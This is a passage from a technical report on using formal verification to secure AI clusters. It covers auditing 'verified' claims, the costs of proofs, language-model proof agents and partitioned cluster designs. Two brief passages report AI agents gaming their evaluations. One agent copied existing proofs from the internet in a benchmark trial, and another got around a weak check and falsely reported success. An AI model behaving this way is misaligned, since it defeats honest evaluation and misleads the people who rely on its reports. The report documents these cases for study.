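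| Event | done[1] | done[2] | count | latest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worker 1 finishes checkpoint 1 and reports it | {1} | { } | 1 | 0 |
| Worker 2 finishes checkpoint 1 and reports it twice; the first message arrives | {1, 2} | { } | 2, then 0 | 1 |
| Worker 1 finishes checkpoint 2 and reports it | {1, 2} | {1} | 1 | 1 |
| Worker 2's second message about checkpoint 1 arrives | {1, 2} | {1} | 2, then 0 | 2 |

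The last event breaks the invariant because worker 2 hasn't finished checkpoint 2. If its machine fails now, the job will try to restart from an incomplete checkpoint, and the coordinator may already have deleted checkpoint 1 to save space. An ordinary test would expose the error only if the repeated message happened to arrive at the wrong moment, whereas a model checker tries every order of events.

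The design can be fixed by having each message name its worker and checkpoint. The coordinator can then record the workers that have reported checkpoint c in a set, reported[c], and change `latest` to c only when that set contains all N workers. Workers report a checkpoint only after finishing it, so reported[c] ⊆ done[c] and the invariant holds. This argument covers any number of workers, while a model checker covers only the numbers it is run with. The argument assumes that nobody deletes or overwrites the latest checkpoint, and that "finished" means the data would survive a power failure.

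A coordinator that never accepted a new checkpoint would satisfy the invariant, so the specification also needs a liveness property: if the workers keep running and every message eventually arrives, `latest` must eventually increase.

Amazon engineers new to TLA+ got useful results within two to three weeks, so a first version of this specification might take about as long. The team could then test the real code as Amazon tests ShardStore, with random crashes and repeated messages, and check it against a reference model. That model would be a table of which workers have finished each checkpoint.

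### Schedulers and key servers

A job scheduler has similar problems. It should never give one GPU to two customers at once, but a machine can lose contact with the scheduler and keep running its job. If the scheduler assumes the job has stopped and assigns the GPU to someone else, both customers may use it once the connection returns. A model checker would include the lost connection as one of the possible steps.

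A key server that releases the keys to encrypted weights is an even better target for lighter formal methods because it has few operations. It should never release a key to a machine after an operator has withdrawn approval for that machine's software. The server could break this rule if the operator withdraws approval after the server checks it but before the server releases the key. This resembles the late-change fault in NVIDIA's Container Toolkit.

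### Where these methods transfer badly

A model of a component takes a lot of work to maintain when the component's interface changes quickly. Bornholt and colleagues limited this work by modelling components whose interfaces had become stable. A serving engine has few such components, though its code for assigning memory to requests might qualify.

Numerical code is also a poor fit, because a comparison with a reference model has to allow for rounding. Kani timed out on one Hifitime check because the code called the sine function.

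None of these methods reliably predicts how a system behaves under heavy load. When a server slows down, its clients may time out and resend their requests, which slows it further. Thousands of workers all reading a checkpoint after a restart could overload storage in this way, even if the protocol is correct. Amazon uses simulations to study such failures, but its 2025 review describes the available tools as in their early stages.

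Finally, someone has to keep the specification up to date, which Wasmtime's developers had failed to do for their compiler. The ShardStore team reduced the risk of outdated models by writing its models in Rust, the same language as the product, and using them in ordinary unit tests, so a code change that doesn't match the model often breaks the build. A research group that replaces its training code every few months would gain little from modeling that code in detail, but it could still specify the checkpoint protocol if successive versions share it.

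## Testing a claim that a component is verified

A supplier can truthfully call a component verified even if the proof covers only one kind of error, an old release or a configuration that the buyer doesn't use. Andronick, in *What's verified, what's not, and what does it mean?*, warns that people use the word for properties as weak as "no division by 0" and as strong as full functional correctness. A buyer or auditor can find out what a claim means by asking these questions in order:

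1. Which property does the proof establish?
2. Which version, configuration and functions does it cover?
3. What does it assume about the compiler, the hardware and the callers?
4. Does the specification require everything the buyer needs?
5. Does the proof cover side channels?
6. Which unverified code connects the proved part to the rest of the system, and how does the supplier test it?
7. Who can rerun the proof, and does the supplier rerun it for every release?

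The early questions take the least work. If a proof covers only memory safety and the buyer needs confidentiality, the buyer can stop after the first answer.

### Properties and configurations

seL4's documentation shows what a good answer to the first question looks like. In seL4's *Supported platforms*, the label "FC" means that a board has complete proofs of functional correctness, while "Verified" means that it also has proofs of integrity and information flow. An operator who wants to keep one customer's secrets from another needs a board with the "Verified" label, because a functionally correct kernel can still leak.

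Whether a kernel is verified depends on its configuration as well as the board it runs on. seL4's *Verified Configurations* lists proofs covering functional correctness, integrity, confidentiality and the compiled binary for the Sabre Lite, an Arm board, but only with floating-point support and hypervisor mode turned off. No verified configuration on any board covers the IOMMU, the debugging interfaces or the kernel's start-up code.

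The seL4 project reports defects in two features that its proofs do not cover, the multicore version and the support for Intel's virtualization extensions. A GPU server would normally need both.

Until recently, seL4's proofs might no longer apply if a user changed boards, because they relied on each board's constants, such as the memory addresses of its devices. According to the seL4 summit abstracts (2025), the proofs held for only 5 of the 29 supported boards when the INSPECTA project began under a DARPA programme to make verification less dependent on experts.

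Suppose a proof uses the fact that a device at address 1,000 lies outside the kernel's memory, which starts at 8,000. On a board with the device at 3,000, the same argument works, but someone has to edit the proof. A generic proof replaces 1,000 with a variable d and assumes only that the device's addresses don't overlap the kernel's memory. A tool can check that assumption automatically for each new board.

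With techniques like these, the share of Arm boards with proofs rose in a year from 13% to 90%, or from 3 to about 20 of the original 22. One new board needed no work from proof engineers. But these figures don't distinguish between the properties proved, and the security proofs for 64-bit Arm are still in progress, so a buyer has to ask the first question again for each board.

### Assumptions about compilers, hardware and callers

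A supplier can sometimes remove an assumption from a proof. In 2020, the seL4 team announced a proof of its C code for 64-bit RISC-V, but the proof assumed that the compiler was correct. Heiser (2021), in *seL4 on RISC-V Verified to Binary Code*, reports that the team had extended the proof to the compiled program, so users no longer had to trust the compiler.

Hardware assumptions are harder to remove, as the RISC-V start-up flaw and GPUBreach showed. The seL4 developers have found small defects in every class of code their proofs don't cover, including code that depends on assumptions about the hardware and the compiler.

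Assumptions about callers are easy to overlook because the buyer has to meet them. seL4's integrity theorem holds only if the system's configuration doesn't give isolated programs write access to each other. Its confidentiality theorem applies only between scheduling domains, which are groups of programs that take turns on the processor. An operator who puts two customers in the same domain has no proof of confidentiality between them, even on a fully verified board.

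### A contract that omits one register

Suppose a hypervisor calls this function when a customer's virtual machine shuts down:

```
release(vm):
    for each page p of vm:
        fill p with zeros
        owner[p] = none
```

The specification, titled "erase memory on release", requires every byte of those pages to be 0 and every page to have no owner. The code meets this contract. But the processor also holds data in registers, and the contract doesn't mention them. Suppose customer A's machine has left part of an encryption key, the value 90, in a register called v7:

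| Moment | A's pages | v7 |
|---|---|---|
| Before release | Contain the key | 90 |
| After release | All zeros | 90 |
| Customer B starts on the same core | All zeros | 90, which B can read |

A noninterference proof could expose the mistake by comparing this run with one in which A leaves 60 in v7. B would read different values in the two runs, so the proof would fail. But if the processor model also omits v7, this proof succeeds too.

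An auditor can look for gaps in a specification by deliberately breaking the code. Suppose the developers add a line that clears register v7. If the auditor deletes that line and the proof still succeeds, the specification doesn't require the code to clear the register.

Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, tested IronFleet, a verified library that keeps copies of a service's state on several servers. They changed seven lines so that the servers no longer recognised repeated requests, and the proof still succeeded. A request to add 1 to a counter could then add 2 if the network delivered it twice. IronFleet's developers replied that they knew about this and didn't consider it a bug, because their definition of correctness didn't guarantee that a repeated request would take effect only once. They added a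 comment to the code to make this clear, but a buyer whose application relied on that guarantee would still have had no proof of it.

### Side channels and time protection

A proof of functional correctness doesn't cover how long a program takes to run, so it can't rule out leaks through caches, which are small, fast memories that hold recently used data.

Suppose an attacker reads address x, which brings its contents into the cache. The victim then runs on the same core. If its secret bit is 1, it reads an address that pushes x out of the cache, and if the bit is 0, it reads one that doesn't. When the attacker reads x again, the value is the same in both cases, but the read might take 4 processor cycles if the bit was 0 and 200 if it was 1. A model that records only values omits this timing difference, so even a noninterference proof can succeed despite the leak.

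Ironclad Apps are verified server programs. Their developers proved noninterference properties and verified the code down to assembly language, including the operating system and drivers. But Huang, Ebersold and colleagues (2023) note in the extended version of a review of verified systems that the hardware model wasn't detailed enough to rule out leaks through timing or caches.

seL4's researchers have proposed a set of defences called time protection. The kernel divides the large shared cache between domains, so that one domain can't push out another's data. Each domain also gets its own copy of the kernel, because running shared kernel code would leave traces in the cache. The kernel can't usefully divide the smaller caches inside a core, so it clears them whenever it switches domains. Clearing takes longer if the previous domain changed more data, which could itself reveal something.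 The kernel therefore waits for a fixed time. If clearing takes between 10 and 40 microseconds, for example, the next domain always starts after 40.

The researchers have built a prototype and formally described these mechanisms, aiming to connect them to seL4's noninterference proof. But time protection isn't on seL4's list of proved properties, so buyers should treat it as research. Time protection also requires a processor that can clear all the relevant state inside a core, and many can't. Programs running at the same time on different cores can still slow each other down through their shared memory bus.

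### Sixteen bugs in three verified systems

Fonseca and colleagues examined IronFleet and two other research systems: Verdi, which also keeps copies of a service's state, and Chapar, a database spread over several servers. They spent more than eight months reading code and specifications and testing the systems with duplicated packets, interrupted disk writes and other faults. The team also checked whether bugs from one system, or from similar unverified systems, occurred in the others.

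| System | Specification | Verification tools | Unverified interface code | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IronFleet | 1 | 3 | 0 | 4 |
| Verdi | 0 | 0 | 8 | 8 |
| Chapar | 1 | 0 | 3 | 4 |
| All | 2 | 3 | 11 | 16 |

Nine of the 11 bugs in the interface code, which connects the proved part to the network and the disk, could make servers crash or hang. Verdi, for example, erased its old snapshot of the data before it had safely written the new one, so a crash in between lost data. Another Verdi crash came from code that the tools had generated from the proved program. When a server rejoined after missing more than 500,000 requests, a function on another server ran out of stack memory, which the proof did not cover.

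Fonseca and colleagues looked specifically for bugs in the proved protocols and found none. Among 555 bugs reported over a year in four unverified systems, they counted 12 protocol bugs, with at least one in each system. The numbers aren't directly comparable, because the unverified systems have far more features and users, but the result suggests that the proofs prevented the errors they were meant to prevent. The parts of the verified systems that did have bugs were typically only a few hundred lines long, which an auditor can read and test. The team's tests of the assumptions behind the proofs detect 13 of the 16 bugs.

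A later review, *Lessons from Formally Verified Deployed Software Systems* (Huang, Ebersold and colleagues, 2026), surveys 32 systems in actual use and reports that 22 of the teams depended on unverified elements. One of the systems, CoCon, manages submissions to academic conferences and has a proof of confidentiality, but a bug in its unverified web interface made privacy violations possible. The bug was discovered only when a second conference used the system. The review also mentions three mistakes in the specifications of Ironclad Apps, which people found by reading the specifications. It probably understates such problems because it relies heavily on papers by the systems' own developers, who usually report successes.

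### Rerunning the proof

A proof applies only to the code that the developers checked, and Huang and colleagues had difficulty finding out whether projects verified their later updates. Unverified updates can introduce flaws, such as the one in Wasmtime's compiler, which arrived with new rules that nobody had added to the formal model. An auditor should ask for the record of the proof run for the exact release the buyer will install.

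The auditor should also check that the tools can report failure. When IronFleet's prover crashed, the build tool failed to detect the crash message and accepted any program as verified, even one that asserted "false". Running the tools on a false statement takes minutes and would have exposed this bug. Anyone can download seL4's proofs and run this test, but a buyer of a closed product has to rely on the supplier or an outside reviewer.

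### A worked audit of Amazon's claim

At the launch of the Nitro Isolation Engine, Saidi called Nitro "the first formally verified cloud hypervisor". The table compares this claim with what Amazon has said in its announcements and talks.

| Question | Amazon's answer | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Property | Confidentiality and integrity, functional correctness, no runtime errors, memory safety | Public |
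| Version, configuration and functions | Graviton5; hypercalls that start, run and shut down a virtual machine; no version number or full list | Partial |
| Assumptions | Rust compiler and hardware given as examples; white paper for details | Partial |
| Specification | Summaries in prose; full text not open to outsiders | Partial |
| Side channels | No mention of timing in the listed properties | Missing |
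| Unverified code nearby | PCI device management and the virtual interrupt controller still to do; tests described in general terms | Partial |
| Who can rerun the proof | Amazon; third-party access planned | Public |
| Rerun for every release | A promise to maintain the proofs as features are added | Partial |

The answer to who can rerun the proof is public but unsatisfactory. A public PLDI tutorial, *Deep dive into the AWS Nitro Isolation Engine* (2026), teaches the method, but outsiders can't yet check the engine itself.

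In its slides, AWS (2026) promises "No unauthorized information flow between VMs". Read literally, this would also rule out leaks through timing. A buyer should ask whether it does, and should request a list of the permitted flows that Mulligan mentions. The answer matters most to customers who fear an attack from another customer's VM on the same machine.

If a buyer trusts Amazon's account, the answers justify relying on the engine to keep virtual machines' memory separate during the listed operations, but not assuming that another customer on the same machine can't learn anything from timing. A buyer concerned about this can rent a whole machine.

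### Does the word "verified" breed false confidence?

Critics worry that a manager who hears "verified" will cut back on testing or delay updates. Defenders reply that ordinary software depends on similar assumptions about compilers, hardware and callers, but its developers rarely write them down. An auditor can read and test the assumptions behind a proof.

The evidence supports this reply for people who do that work. Fonseca and colleagues used the assumptions to decide where to aim their tests, and the defects that the seL4 team found after 2009 were in parts its proofs don't cover. But a list of assumptions may omit something the model doesn't represent, such as stack memory in Verdi. Experts can also miss gaps in a specification. Fonseca and colleagues say it wasn't obvious to them at first that IronFleet's specification omitted the guarantee about repeated requests. And in the dispute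 over libcrux, the supplier and its critic couldn't agree on which code counted as verified. None of these cases shows how managers react to the word "verified", so the critics may be right about buyers who never read the assumptions.

The label "verified" may soon carry legal weight in the European Union, where the Cyber Resilience Act applies in full from December 2027. Andronick reports in the seL4 summit abstracts (2026) that the draft standard for operating systems now includes formal verification as a way to establish functional correctness, integrity and confidentiality. She proposed these additions and runs a company that sells verification services. Authorities will presume that products following the final standard comply with the Act. A manufacturer could use a proof for one board to support claims about a kernel built for another, unless assessors ask which configuration the proof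 covers.

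## Estimating the cost of proofs and their effect on speed

A proof costs money to write and to repair when a code change breaks it. The verified component may also run more slowly than the one it replaces, and on a large cluster even a small slowdown can cost more than the proof.

### What seL4's proof cost

The best cost records come from seL4, whose developers counted part of their work week by week. Klein and colleagues (2014), in *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel*, give these figures:

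| Work | Person-years |
|---|---|
| Design and code | 2.2 |
| General methods and tools | 9 |
| Specifications | 0.5 |
| Proof of functional correctness | 11 |
| Proofs of integrity and confidentiality | 4.1 |
| Check of the compiled binary | 2 |
| Proof of a faster path for messages | 0.4 |

The nine person-years spent on methods produced tools and libraries that later projects can reuse. The team therefore estimates that a similar new kernel would need eight person-years, six for the proof and two for the kernel itself. It estimates the cost per line of code at $362 for seL4, counting the work in the first four rows, and $127 for the similar kernel.

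These dollar figures depend heavily on wages. The $362 figure implies about $139,000 per person-year, while NICTA (2009), the Australian institute where the team worked, put the project at 25 person-years and $6 million, or $240,000 per person-year. NICTA compared the $6 million with $87 million for a conventional security certification at a high level. The 2014 paper's rule of thumb for the same level, $1,000 per line, gives only $8.7 million, so the proof is still cheaper, but by much less.

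The effort of maintaining a proof depends more on what a code change affects than on how large it is. Klein and colleagues report that small optimizations written in a day took two to three days to verify. A new system call that combined existing ones took a day to build and less than a week to prove. But adding single-use reply capabilities changed under 5% of the code, and the team spent about a person-year repairing the proof because the change broke invariants throughout the kernel.

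### Scaling up to a million lines

Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind seL4, counted 200,000 lines of proof for 7,500 verified lines of C in 2009, or about 27 to one. At that ratio, a machine-learning framework of a million lines would need 27 million lines of proof. The effort is harder to extrapolate. If seL4 took 20 person-years for roughly 10,000 lines, a program of n lines would take

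20 × (n / 10,000)^k person-years.

The framework would take 2,000 person-years if effort grows in proportion to size (k = 1) and 200,000 if it grows with the square of size (k = 2). *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* argues for k = 2, citing evidence that proof size grows with the square of specification size and that the specifications of seL4's components grow in proportion to their code. This is plausible because every operation in a kernel has to preserve every invariant, so doubling the number of operations and the number of invariants quadruples the number of pairs to check.

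A framework might do better than that, because many of its numerical operations don't share state and each could have its own contract. In other ways it would be harder to verify than seL4, because it contains C++, Python and floating-point arithmetic, calls proprietary GPU libraries, and changes constantly. The ratio also depends on the tools, since Atmosphere needed only about three lines of proof per line of code. The calculation is too rough to set a budget, but it is good enough to rule out a full proof by hand, which would cost $600 million even at 2,000 person-years and $300,000 per person-year.

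### Proofs of single functions by language models

*Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification* (2026) attributes the scarcity of verified software to the need to write proofs by hand, "more than any limitation of the underlying theory". Language models have made this work far cheaper. The table gives results for proofs in Verus. A lemma is an intermediate result used to prove a larger one.

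| Task | Model | Success | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| VeruSAGE-Bench, 849 tasks | o4-mini | 17% | $0.80 per task |
| Same | GPT-5 | 50% | $1.30 per task |
| Same | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 81% | $5.60 per task |
| Same | Claude Opus 4.5 | 94% | $13.65 per task |
| 460 of these tasks without the human experts' lemmas | Claude Opus 4.5 | 87% | $52 per task |
| The hardest project, without lemmas | Claude Opus 4.5 | 41% | $96 per task |
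| SeVerus, 60 targets without lemmas | GPT-6 Sol | 52 of 60 | about $1.70 per attempt |
| Same | GPT-6 Luna | 49 of 60 | about $0.35 per attempt |

The SeVerus costs are averages over easier and harder versions of each target, and each attempt had a limit of $5.

VeruSAGE-Bench (Yang et al.) expresses doubt that developers will pay tens or hundreds of dollars to verify a function each time they edit it. That doubt is probably justified for code that changes daily. But an engineer who costs $300,000 a year costs about $150 an hour, so a $52 proof costs as much as roughly 20 minutes of that engineer's time, which is a low price for a small isolation component.

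The larger problem is dividing a long proof into lemmas. *SEVERUS* (Silva, Afonso et al., 2026) measures this by removing a project's existing proof piece by piece. One example is a function that checks whether a list is in ascending order and no value appears more than twice. Its proof uses 17 lemmas, from which *SEVERUS* creates 24 levels of difficulty. The agent has to prove one missing lemma at the first level, and by the last it is given only the function and its contract.

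GPT-6 Sol reached the last level for 52 of 60 targets but could reliably solve only 35% of all levels. Its failures were on the longest proofs, which have the most levels and usually concern a project's main theorem. The longest proof, about programs that manage a Kubernetes cluster, has 894 levels, and GPT-6 Sol reliably got no further than level 23. In 11 attempts during an early trial, the agent downloaded the original project and copied its proofs. Silva and colleagues discarded those results and cut off the agent's internet access.

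Smaller models can also reduce the cost. *Reducing the Costs of Proof Synthesis on Rust Systems* (2026) describes a model with 32 billion parameters trained on 6.9 million machine-generated Rust programs with proofs. On tasks from VeruSAGE-Bench, it solved 49% at 2% of the cost of Claude Sonnet 4.5, which solved 54%. Both models had 100 tries per task, which is reasonable because the verifier rejects every wrong proof. But the small model doesn't match Sonnet 4.5 at its best, since Sonnet solved 81% of the full benchmark as a coding agent that could run Verus at any time.

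Liu and colleagues report that KVerus proved 23 functions in the memory-management module of the Asterinas kernel, and that the developers accepted the proofs. The proofs make up 21% of the module's proof code. KVerus looks up the definitions and lemmas relevant to each function before it asks a model for a proof. It succeeded on 51% of tasks that depend on several files, compared with 4.5% for repeated prompting without this lookup.

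Estimates of the labour saved are less certain. *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* (2026) reports an average saving of 71.1%, but this figure comes from a simulation. The researchers gave their system the first part of an expert's proof and measured how much it could finish. A real engineer wouldn't know in advance when to hand the proof over to the system.

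### Whole systems that AI agents proved

In 2026, researchers also used AI agents to verify complete systems. In *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026) used Claude Code to verify xv6, a small Unix-like kernel used in teaching. *SafeJIT* (Ebner, 2026) describes a small JavaScript engine that agents wrote and verified. The engine includes a just-in-time compiler, which translates a program into machine code while the program runs.

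| System | Lines of code | Lines of proof | People's time | Upkeep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| seL4 | 8,700 | 200,000 | 20.5 person-years, including 9 for methods | Two to three days for a one-day optimization; a person-year for one far-reaching change |
| ShardStore, lighter methods | 44,048 | None; models and tests about a fifth as long as the code | 1.75 person-years by specialists | Other engineers wrote or changed 18% of the models and tests |
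| xv6 | 6,657 | 1.6 million | Two researchers, 102 days | No record yet |
| SafeJIT | about 6,500 | 485,000 | One researcher, four weeks | No record yet |

The two researchers spent less than one person-year on xv6, even assuming they worked on it every day and including the time to develop their method. That is less than a twentieth of the effort for seL4's correctness proof, though it doesn't include the cost of the models. The comparison isn't exact, because the two proofs cover different properties and the newer team started with better tools. Still, the forecast in the essay on cyber resilience that AI would speed up verification by three to ten times over the next few years now looks too low for small systems.

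The xv6 proof covers the compiled kernel, interrupts and sudden power failures, as well as the multiple cores and direct memory access that seL4's proofs leave out. The work exposed 11 bugs in xv6 and one in the official RISC-V model. The proof doesn't cover noninterference or guarantee that programs keep making progress.

SafeJIT's theorem is narrower. It guarantees that, in a model of a Linux process, the engine never crashes on any input. It doesn't guarantee correct answers or, by itself, rule out writing to the wrong object in the engine's own memory. Ebner says the internal proof establishes stronger facts that prevent such errors. He hasn't yet released the code or the proofs, so outsiders can't rerun them.

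These proofs run to about 240 lines per line of code for xv6 and 75 for SafeJIT. Ebner calls that ratio prohibitive for people but manageable for agents. Proof length is therefore no longer a good guide to the cost of writing a proof. It may still matter for maintenance, since an organization that adopts such a proof will probably need agents to repair it.

Verification researchers also led both projects. Kaashoek and Zeldovich designed the main layers, abstractions and specifications, and their prompts together were about three times as long as their paper. A company without such experts is unlikely to get the same result in 102 days.

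### Who writes the specification

The benchmarks measure only how well a model proves that code meets a specification someone else wrote. Tasks in VeruSAGE-Bench come with an average of 498 lines of specification. Yang and colleagues say they have no evidence that models can divide a whole project's goal into the right contracts. SeVerus rejects any answer that changes a contract or the program's code, and companies should apply the same rule to agents that write proofs.

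seL4's specifications took only half a person-year to write, but the proof exposed many errors in them. NICTA counted about 150 bugs in the specification and another 150 in the design, besides those in the C code. Developers can't simply freeze a specification on the first day and hand it to an agent. They have to decide, each time a proof fails, whether the code or the specification is wrong.

A successful proof doesn't settle that question either. *The Prover Is the Judge* (2026) describes security software that AI agents wrote and proved in SPARK. An encoder for post-quantum cryptography that worked for only one set of parameters passed its proof, and so did a routine that derived keys in the wrong order, because nobody had specified the properties they violated. In another case, the agent got around a weak check and reported success.

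As agents take over the proofs, more of the human work will be reading and testing specifications. For xv6, these are the main theorem and the hardware models. An operator planning such a project should budget for at least two people who understand the component and can review its specifications independently.

### When a slow layer matters

Suppose a call into a verified layer takes c seconds longer than a call into the layer it replaces, and a program makes r such calls per second on one core. The share of the core's time that this takes is

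overhead = c × r.

seL4 provides a real value for c. On an Arm processor running at 532 MHz, sending a short message took 227 cycles in the verified version and 188 in the fastest unverified one, a difference of 39 cycles. At 100,000 messages per second, this adds 3.9 million cycles, or 0.7% of the processor's time. At 1,000 messages per second, it adds 0.007%.

Some of this time goes to necessary checks. Before verification, the optimized message path took 224 cycles. The proof exposed cases that the path handled wrongly, and fixing them raised the figure to 259. Later optimizations brought it down to 227.

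The next table uses an invented c of 2 microseconds and invented call rates to show how much the workload matters.

| Workload | Calls per second | Overhead on one core |
|---|---|---|
| Long GPU computation | 50 | 0.01% |
| Serving many short requests | 5,000 | 1% |
| Network traffic, one call per packet | 200,000 | 40% |
| The same traffic, 64 packets per call | 3,125 | 0.6% |

Long GPU computations rarely cross into the hypervisor or the kernel. If the CPU prepares the next piece of work while the GPU is busy, the extra time may not delay the job. Network and storage software crosses far more often, so engineers should measure it first and group packets or disk requests where they can.

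The formula doesn't include slowdowns between calls, such as a second address translation or poorly optimized machine code. Averages can also hide occasional long delays on a single machine. In training, such a delay holds up thousands of GPUs if they all have to wait for the slowest machine at each step.

### An illustrative budget

A hypothetical operator runs a cluster that costs $1 billion a year. The operator pays for 20 person-years of proof work at $300,000 each, then keeps two engineers to maintain the proof. The verified layer reduces the cluster's throughput by 1%.

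| Cost | Once | Each year | Over three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing the proof | $6 million | | $6 million |
| Upkeep | | $0.6 million | $1.8 million |
| Lost throughput | | $10 million | $30 million |

The proof and its upkeep cost $7.8 million over three years, or $2.6 million a year, which is 0.26% of the cluster's cost. Engineers who cut the slowdown from 1% to 0.7% would therefore save more than the proof and its upkeep cost. If AI agents reduced the proof to one person-year of work, the operator would save $5.7 million once but would still lose $10 million every year to the slowdown. The speed of a verified component therefore deserves at least as much attention as the cost of its proof.

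For a smaller operator whose cluster costs $20 million a year, a 1% slowdown costs $200,000 a year, far less than the $2.6 million for the proof. Such an operator should adopt a component that someone else has proved and maintains, even if it is slightly slower.

The large operator can use the same figures to estimate how much the proof must reduce the risk of theft to be worthwhile. If theft of the model weights would cost the operator $1 billion, the proof must lower the yearly chance of theft by at least 1.26 percentage points to justify its annual cost of $12.6 million. Without the slowdown, 0.26 points would be enough. Nobody can measure these chances precisely, but managers can at least discuss whether such a reduction is believable.

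### Shortages that money doesn't quickly fix

Few engineers know how to specify and prove systems code. *Provable Security* (Shull, 2026), a US Department of War presentation, lists a shortage of expertise in government and industry among the main barriers to wider use. It also lists exaggerated ideas about cost, a lack of official guidance, and the difficulty of fitting proof tools into normal development. The department is considering a five-level scheme that starts with an automatically extracted description of a system's architecture and ends with proofs of functional correctness and security. Many programmes could stop before the last two levels, which would free the few specialists to work on the most critical components.

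Training helps relieve the shortage of people with verification skills, as NVIDIA showed when it went from five SPARK developers to more than 50. AI agents may help more with the proofs than with the shortage, because someone still has to recognise a bad specification. If the only person who understands a proof leaves, the company may have to stop changing the component or give up the proof.

An incompatible interface can also keep verified software from being used. The essay on cyber resilience describes miTLS, a verified implementation of TLS that took ten years to develop but has had little use. Its interface differs from OpenSSL's, so applications would have to be rewritten to use it. A new verified component should therefore keep the interface of the software it replaces, even if a cleaner one would be easier to prove. If that interface changes often, the developers also have to agree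 on a stable part of it before the proof begins.

Closed hardware is the hardest barrier for an outsider to remove. The proofs of xv6 and SafeJIT concern compiled programs, so in principle someone could attempt a similar proof of a GPU's firmware without its source code. The control processors in NVIDIA's H100 use RISC-V, which has an official formal model. But that model doesn't describe the GPU's own registers and memory protection, most of which NVIDIA hasn't documented. An outsider also wouldn't know what the firmware is supposed to do in every case. Only the vendor can supply that information, even if proofs become much easier to produce.

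## Building an AI cluster around verified parts

Nobody is likely to prove a whole serving engine or GPU driver correct soon, but an operator can still benefit from smaller proofs by arranging the cluster so that unproved software has few ways to do damage. The operator leaves the framework unverified and runs it in a partition, a set of machines or virtual machines that can communicate with the rest of the cluster only over listed connections. Every route from the partition to the weights, the keys and the network must pass through a small proved component.

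### One request through four partitions

An illustrative serving cluster might look like this:

| Partition | What it contains | Permitted connections |
|---|---|---|
| Front end | Web server, login, billing | Customers, message gateway |
| Model | Serving engine, PyTorch, GPU driver, decrypted weights | Message gateway, key server |
| Keys | Key server | Model partition |
| Tools | Commands that agents run | Message gateway |

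A customer's request arrives at the front end. The message gateway, a small formally verified program, checks the request's format and length and passes it to the model partition. The reply returns through the gateway, which counts the reply's bytes against the customer's daily limit. The isolation core beneath the virtual machines is also verified, including the code that configures the IOMMU, and it ensures that no other route exists.

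If an attacker takes over the serving engine with a malicious request, they can read the weights and the current prompts, falsify replies or crash the service. But the engine can't connect to the attacker's server, so the stolen data has to leave inside replies. At 10 megabytes a day per account, collecting 1 terabyte of weights would take 100,000 days with one account but only 100 days with 1,000 accounts. So the gateway also has to limit total traffic, and the operator has to look for groups of accounts that behave alike.

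An operator can check such a design on paper by drawing an arrow for each permitted connection and then deleting the proved components. If a path still leads from the weights to the internet, only unproved software controls it. Paths through monitoring systems are easy to miss. For example, a serving engine may send crash reports, which can contain a copy of its memory, to a log server that staff access from office laptops.

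### Why the arrangement matters more than the proof

Suppose an attacker has three independent ways to steal the weights in a given year. A flaw in the framework succeeds with a probability of 10%, stolen credentials with 8%, and a flaw in the hypervisor with 1%. These numbers are invented. The chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − (0.90 × 0.92 × 0.99) = 18.0%.

| Change | Calculation | Chance of theft |
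|---|---|---|
| None | 1 − 0.90 × 0.92 × 0.99 | 18.0% |
| Perfect hypervisor only | 1 − 0.90 × 0.92 | 17.2% |
| Credential risk halved, same hypervisor | 1 − 0.90 × 0.96 × 0.99 | 14.5% |
| Perfect isolation that the framework must break to reach the weights | 1 − 0.92 | 8.0% |

A perfect hypervisor achieves little by itself because an attacker who compromises the framework gets the weights and a connection to the outside without having to break the hypervisor. Halving the credential risk would help more and probably cost less.

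The large improvement comes from putting the perfect isolation between the framework and the weights. This is straightforward for software that doesn't need the weights, such as the front end. A serving engine does need them, so its isolation has to prevent the weights from leaving. If an attacker who controls the engine had a 5% chance of getting the weights past the gateway, the total would be 1 − 0.92 × 0.995, or 8.5%.

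The remaining 8% is the risk of stolen credentials, which no proof of isolation reduces. A thief with an administrator's password may even be able to change the list of permitted connections.

### What DARPA's red team could not reach

The best precedent for this design is HACMS, the DARPA programme behind the seL4 helicopter. *The HACMS program* (Fisher, Launchbury and Richards, 2017) describes tests on a small quadcopter and on Boeing's Little Bird. A professional red team attacked them, knowing the whole design and having all the source code. The team wasn't allowed physical access, and the programme assumed that the hardware worked correctly.

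The red team began with six weeks of access to the unmodified vehicles and found serious vulnerabilities in all of them. The team could connect to the quadcopter in flight, make it ignore its operator, crash the operator's computer and take over the controls.

The researchers then replaced the quadcopter's software with about 80,000 lines of what they called high-assurance code. They proved that the system was memory-safe, that it dropped every malformed or unauthenticated message, and that the motor controller would eventually act on every valid message that arrived. The red team spent another six weeks on the new version and failed to break in.

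For the next phase, the researchers added unverified software. They put a Linux system with a vision program and drivers for the camera and Wi-Fi in one seL4 partition, and the critical code in another. The red team had administrator access to the Linux partition, so it could run anything there. After six weeks, it had not escaped the partition or disrupted the vehicles' operation. In one test, it attacked from inside the quadcopter during a flight. The vision program failed completely, but every function needed for flight kept working.

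In an interview for The Cognitive Revolution's *The Great Security Update*, Kathleen Fisher, who led HACMS, recalls a later attack on the helicopter with two test pilots on board. The camera partition kept crashing and the rest of the system kept restarting it, but the pilots noticed nothing. She says hackers at the DEF CON conference also failed to break into the quadcopter several years later, though she thinks an attack through the hardware would probably work.

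### How far a helicopter resembles a cluster

Fisher and colleagues compare the method to an earthquake retrofit, in which engineers raise an old building and rebuild its foundations. One of their lessons is not to verify all the code. That applies directly to AI clusters, whose operators can't replace most of their software either. The comparison is weaker in other respects:

| | Helicopter | Serving cluster |
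|---|---|---|
| Untrusted software | Camera program with no critical role | Serving engine that holds the weights |
| Main goal | Keep flying safely | Keep weights and prompts secret |
| If the untrusted part fails | The flight continues | Customers lose the service |
| Hardware | A few fixed devices | Many GPUs that access memory directly |
| Attackers | One red team for six weeks | At RAND's Level 4, 100 people for a year |

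The most important difference is the attackers' goal. The HACMS red team tried to disrupt the vehicle, and its partition contained nothing worth stealing. The tests are therefore good evidence that agents' tools or the front end, which don't need the weights, can be confined. They are much weaker evidence for the model partition, where the attacker starts next to the most valuable data.

### One-way links and RAND's data center

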